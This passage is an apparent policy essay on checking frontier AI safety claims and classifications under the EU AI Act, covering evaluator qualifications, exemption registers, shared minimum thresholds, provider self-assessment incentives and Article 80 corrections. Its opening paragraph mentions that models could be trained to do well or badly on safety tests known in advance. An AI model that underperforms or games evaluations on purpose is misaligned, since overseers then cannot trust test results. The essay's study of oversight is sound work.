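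*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the safety claims with the greatest consequences are currently the hardest to reproduce. Other researchers can often repeat a standard benchmark, but the paper rates the reproducibility of a developer's conclusion that its model is safe as "near zero", because nobody can trace the method behind it. Shared tests would solve only part of this problem. Evaluators who got the same score could still disagree about what it means for real attacks, and developers who know a test in advance might train their models to do well or badly on it.

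Qualified outside evaluators can improve testing and the interpretation of results. The EU's AI Office is developing a way to score their qualifications and independence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the subject, be able to assess systemic risks, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

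Such a score shows that an evaluator is suitable, but two suitable evaluators may still disagree. The AI Office could check for this by giving candidates the same old test results and comparing their conclusions. Martino Lena raises the further objection that extra experts still judge models against standards the developers wrote. Evaluators also need access to the models, and she points out that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it, days before the company committed to embedded outside evaluators.

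### Registers and published reasons

The EU's register of exempt systems mainly helps correct wrong assessments after they are made. If two companies sell similar CV tools and only one registers its tool as exempt, a competitor, a journalist or an authority can notice the difference. But the register covers only systems on the Annex III list for which the provider claims an exemption. A provider that decides its product isn't on the list doesn't have to register it, so the most serious mistakes may not appear in the register.

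The register also won't show providers' reasoning. Published reasons would let a reader see whether two assessors disagreed about the facts, the risk or the amount of risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues published reasons for all of their scores, so a critic can challenge one score without redoing the study. Some reasons must stay confidential, such as those describing how to make a pathogen, but a regulator can still read them. An assessor can write a persuasive justification after deciding, so reasons are more informative if they include the evidence that would have changed the decision.

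### A common minimum threshold

Anterola and colleagues combine several of these remedies by proposing common minimum thresholds for all frontier developers and a shared procedure for measuring them. Developers could set stricter thresholds but not looser ones. Outsiders could compare and audit developers' results straight away, and a public body could enforce the thresholds if legislators gave it the power.

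Suppose three developers use different hacking tests, and each finds that its model is below its own threshold. Nobody can tell from these results which model is the most dangerous. Under the proposal, all three would also run the same simulated attack, with the same token budget and the number of attempts fixed in advance. This would standardize the wording, much of the evidence and the decision rule. Assessors could still draw different conclusions about real harm from the same test result, because those conclusions depend on very rough estimates.

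The proposal also has no number for biological weapons, and Anterola and colleagues couldn't harmonise OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks because Anthropic and DeepMind have no equivalent.

Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards for such a fast-moving technology. She would instead let developers make different choices, and her proposed public list would help the AI Office see which choices are common, which developers are regularly outliers, and why.

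A statistical argument supports her approach, since several different tests are less likely than one shared test to miss the same dangerous ability. But a developer normally runs only its own test on its own model, so the variety helps only if somebody runs all the tests on every model, or learns from one developer's results that another's test is weak.

The two proposals are therefore compatible. A shared minimum test would make models comparable, and developers could add their own tests and share the results with the AI Office. This would cost more than either proposal alone, but with only separate tests, the Office could not tell whether a difference in results came from the models or the methods.

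### When assessors judge their own products

None of these remedies removes the incentive for companies that assess themselves to understate their risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act leaves part of the risk assessment to providers and deployers because its criteria are often abstract. A provider that resolves a doubt in its own favour can save a lot of money. The appliedAI Institute cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one product.

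The fines may not outweigh this for a small company. For most breaches by providers, the Act limits a small company's fine to 3 per cent of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. It might also have to withdraw its product, which could matter much more. Some companies may instead classify a system as high-risk when it isn't, and appliedAI assumed in 2023 that companies in doubt would more often choose the high-risk class.

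A noise audit among providers wouldn't reveal this bias, because if every provider reads "preparatory task" generously, their answers will agree closely. To detect it, an authority would have to give the same files to people with no stake in the answer and compare the two groups' averages.

### Correcting a wrong classification

Article 80 of the AI Act lets a market surveillance authority overrule a provider's claim that its listed system isn't high-risk. For example, a company might register its CV tool as performing a preparatory task, but a rejected applicant might complain that the tool ranks people.

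1. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the tool is high-risk, it evaluates the tool against the exemption conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If it finds that the tool is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the requirements by a deadline.
3. If the tool is also used in other member states, the authority tells them and the Commission what it found and what it ordered. The provider must correct every such system it has made available in the EU.
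4. If the provider doesn't comply, the authority can restrict the tool or take it off the market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, and the Commission settles any dispute.

The provider can also be fined if it misses the deadline. The last step matters for consistency because it can turn one authority's view into a common answer for the whole EU. But the procedure begins only when an authority suspects a mistake, and rejected applicants rarely know how a tool works.

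Article 80 also allows authorities to make checks using the register. Random checks would be particularly useful. If an authority examined 100 exemptions chosen at random and found 20 wrong, it could estimate that between about 13 and 29 per cent of all exemptions were wrong. Investigating complaints can't produce such an estimate, because people mostly complain about systems that have caused trouble.

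Serious incident reports can also lead to corrections. Providers of high-risk systems must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner if somebody has died. But this duty doesn't apply to a system that its provider treats as exempt, so a wrong classification can go unnoticed. The applicant's complaint may then be the only warning the authority gets.

A classification can also become wrong when a product changes. Article 6(4) sets no date for a provider to recheck its documented reasons for an exemption. The appliedAI Institute advises start-ups to treat classification as a continuing process, because a new feature or a new group of customers can move a product into another class. As a simple safeguard, the provider could repeat the assessment whenever it changes the system's output or advertised purpose.

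Later assessors can learn from a correction only if they hear about it. Article 80 requires authorities to inform one another about cases that cross borders, but not to publish their findings. A provider with a similar CV tool might repeat a mistake that an authority had already corrected. From 2027, California's SB 53 provides for yearly public summaries of critical safety incidents, but these will be anonymised and combined, so they won't show which judgement failed.

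The EU still has time to improve on this, because the rules for listed systems don't apply until December 2027. The Commission could add each corrected case to the examples in its guidelines, without the company's name, and state which fact changed the answer. It could also include cases where an authority investigated an exemption and upheld it, since providers need to know what is allowed too.
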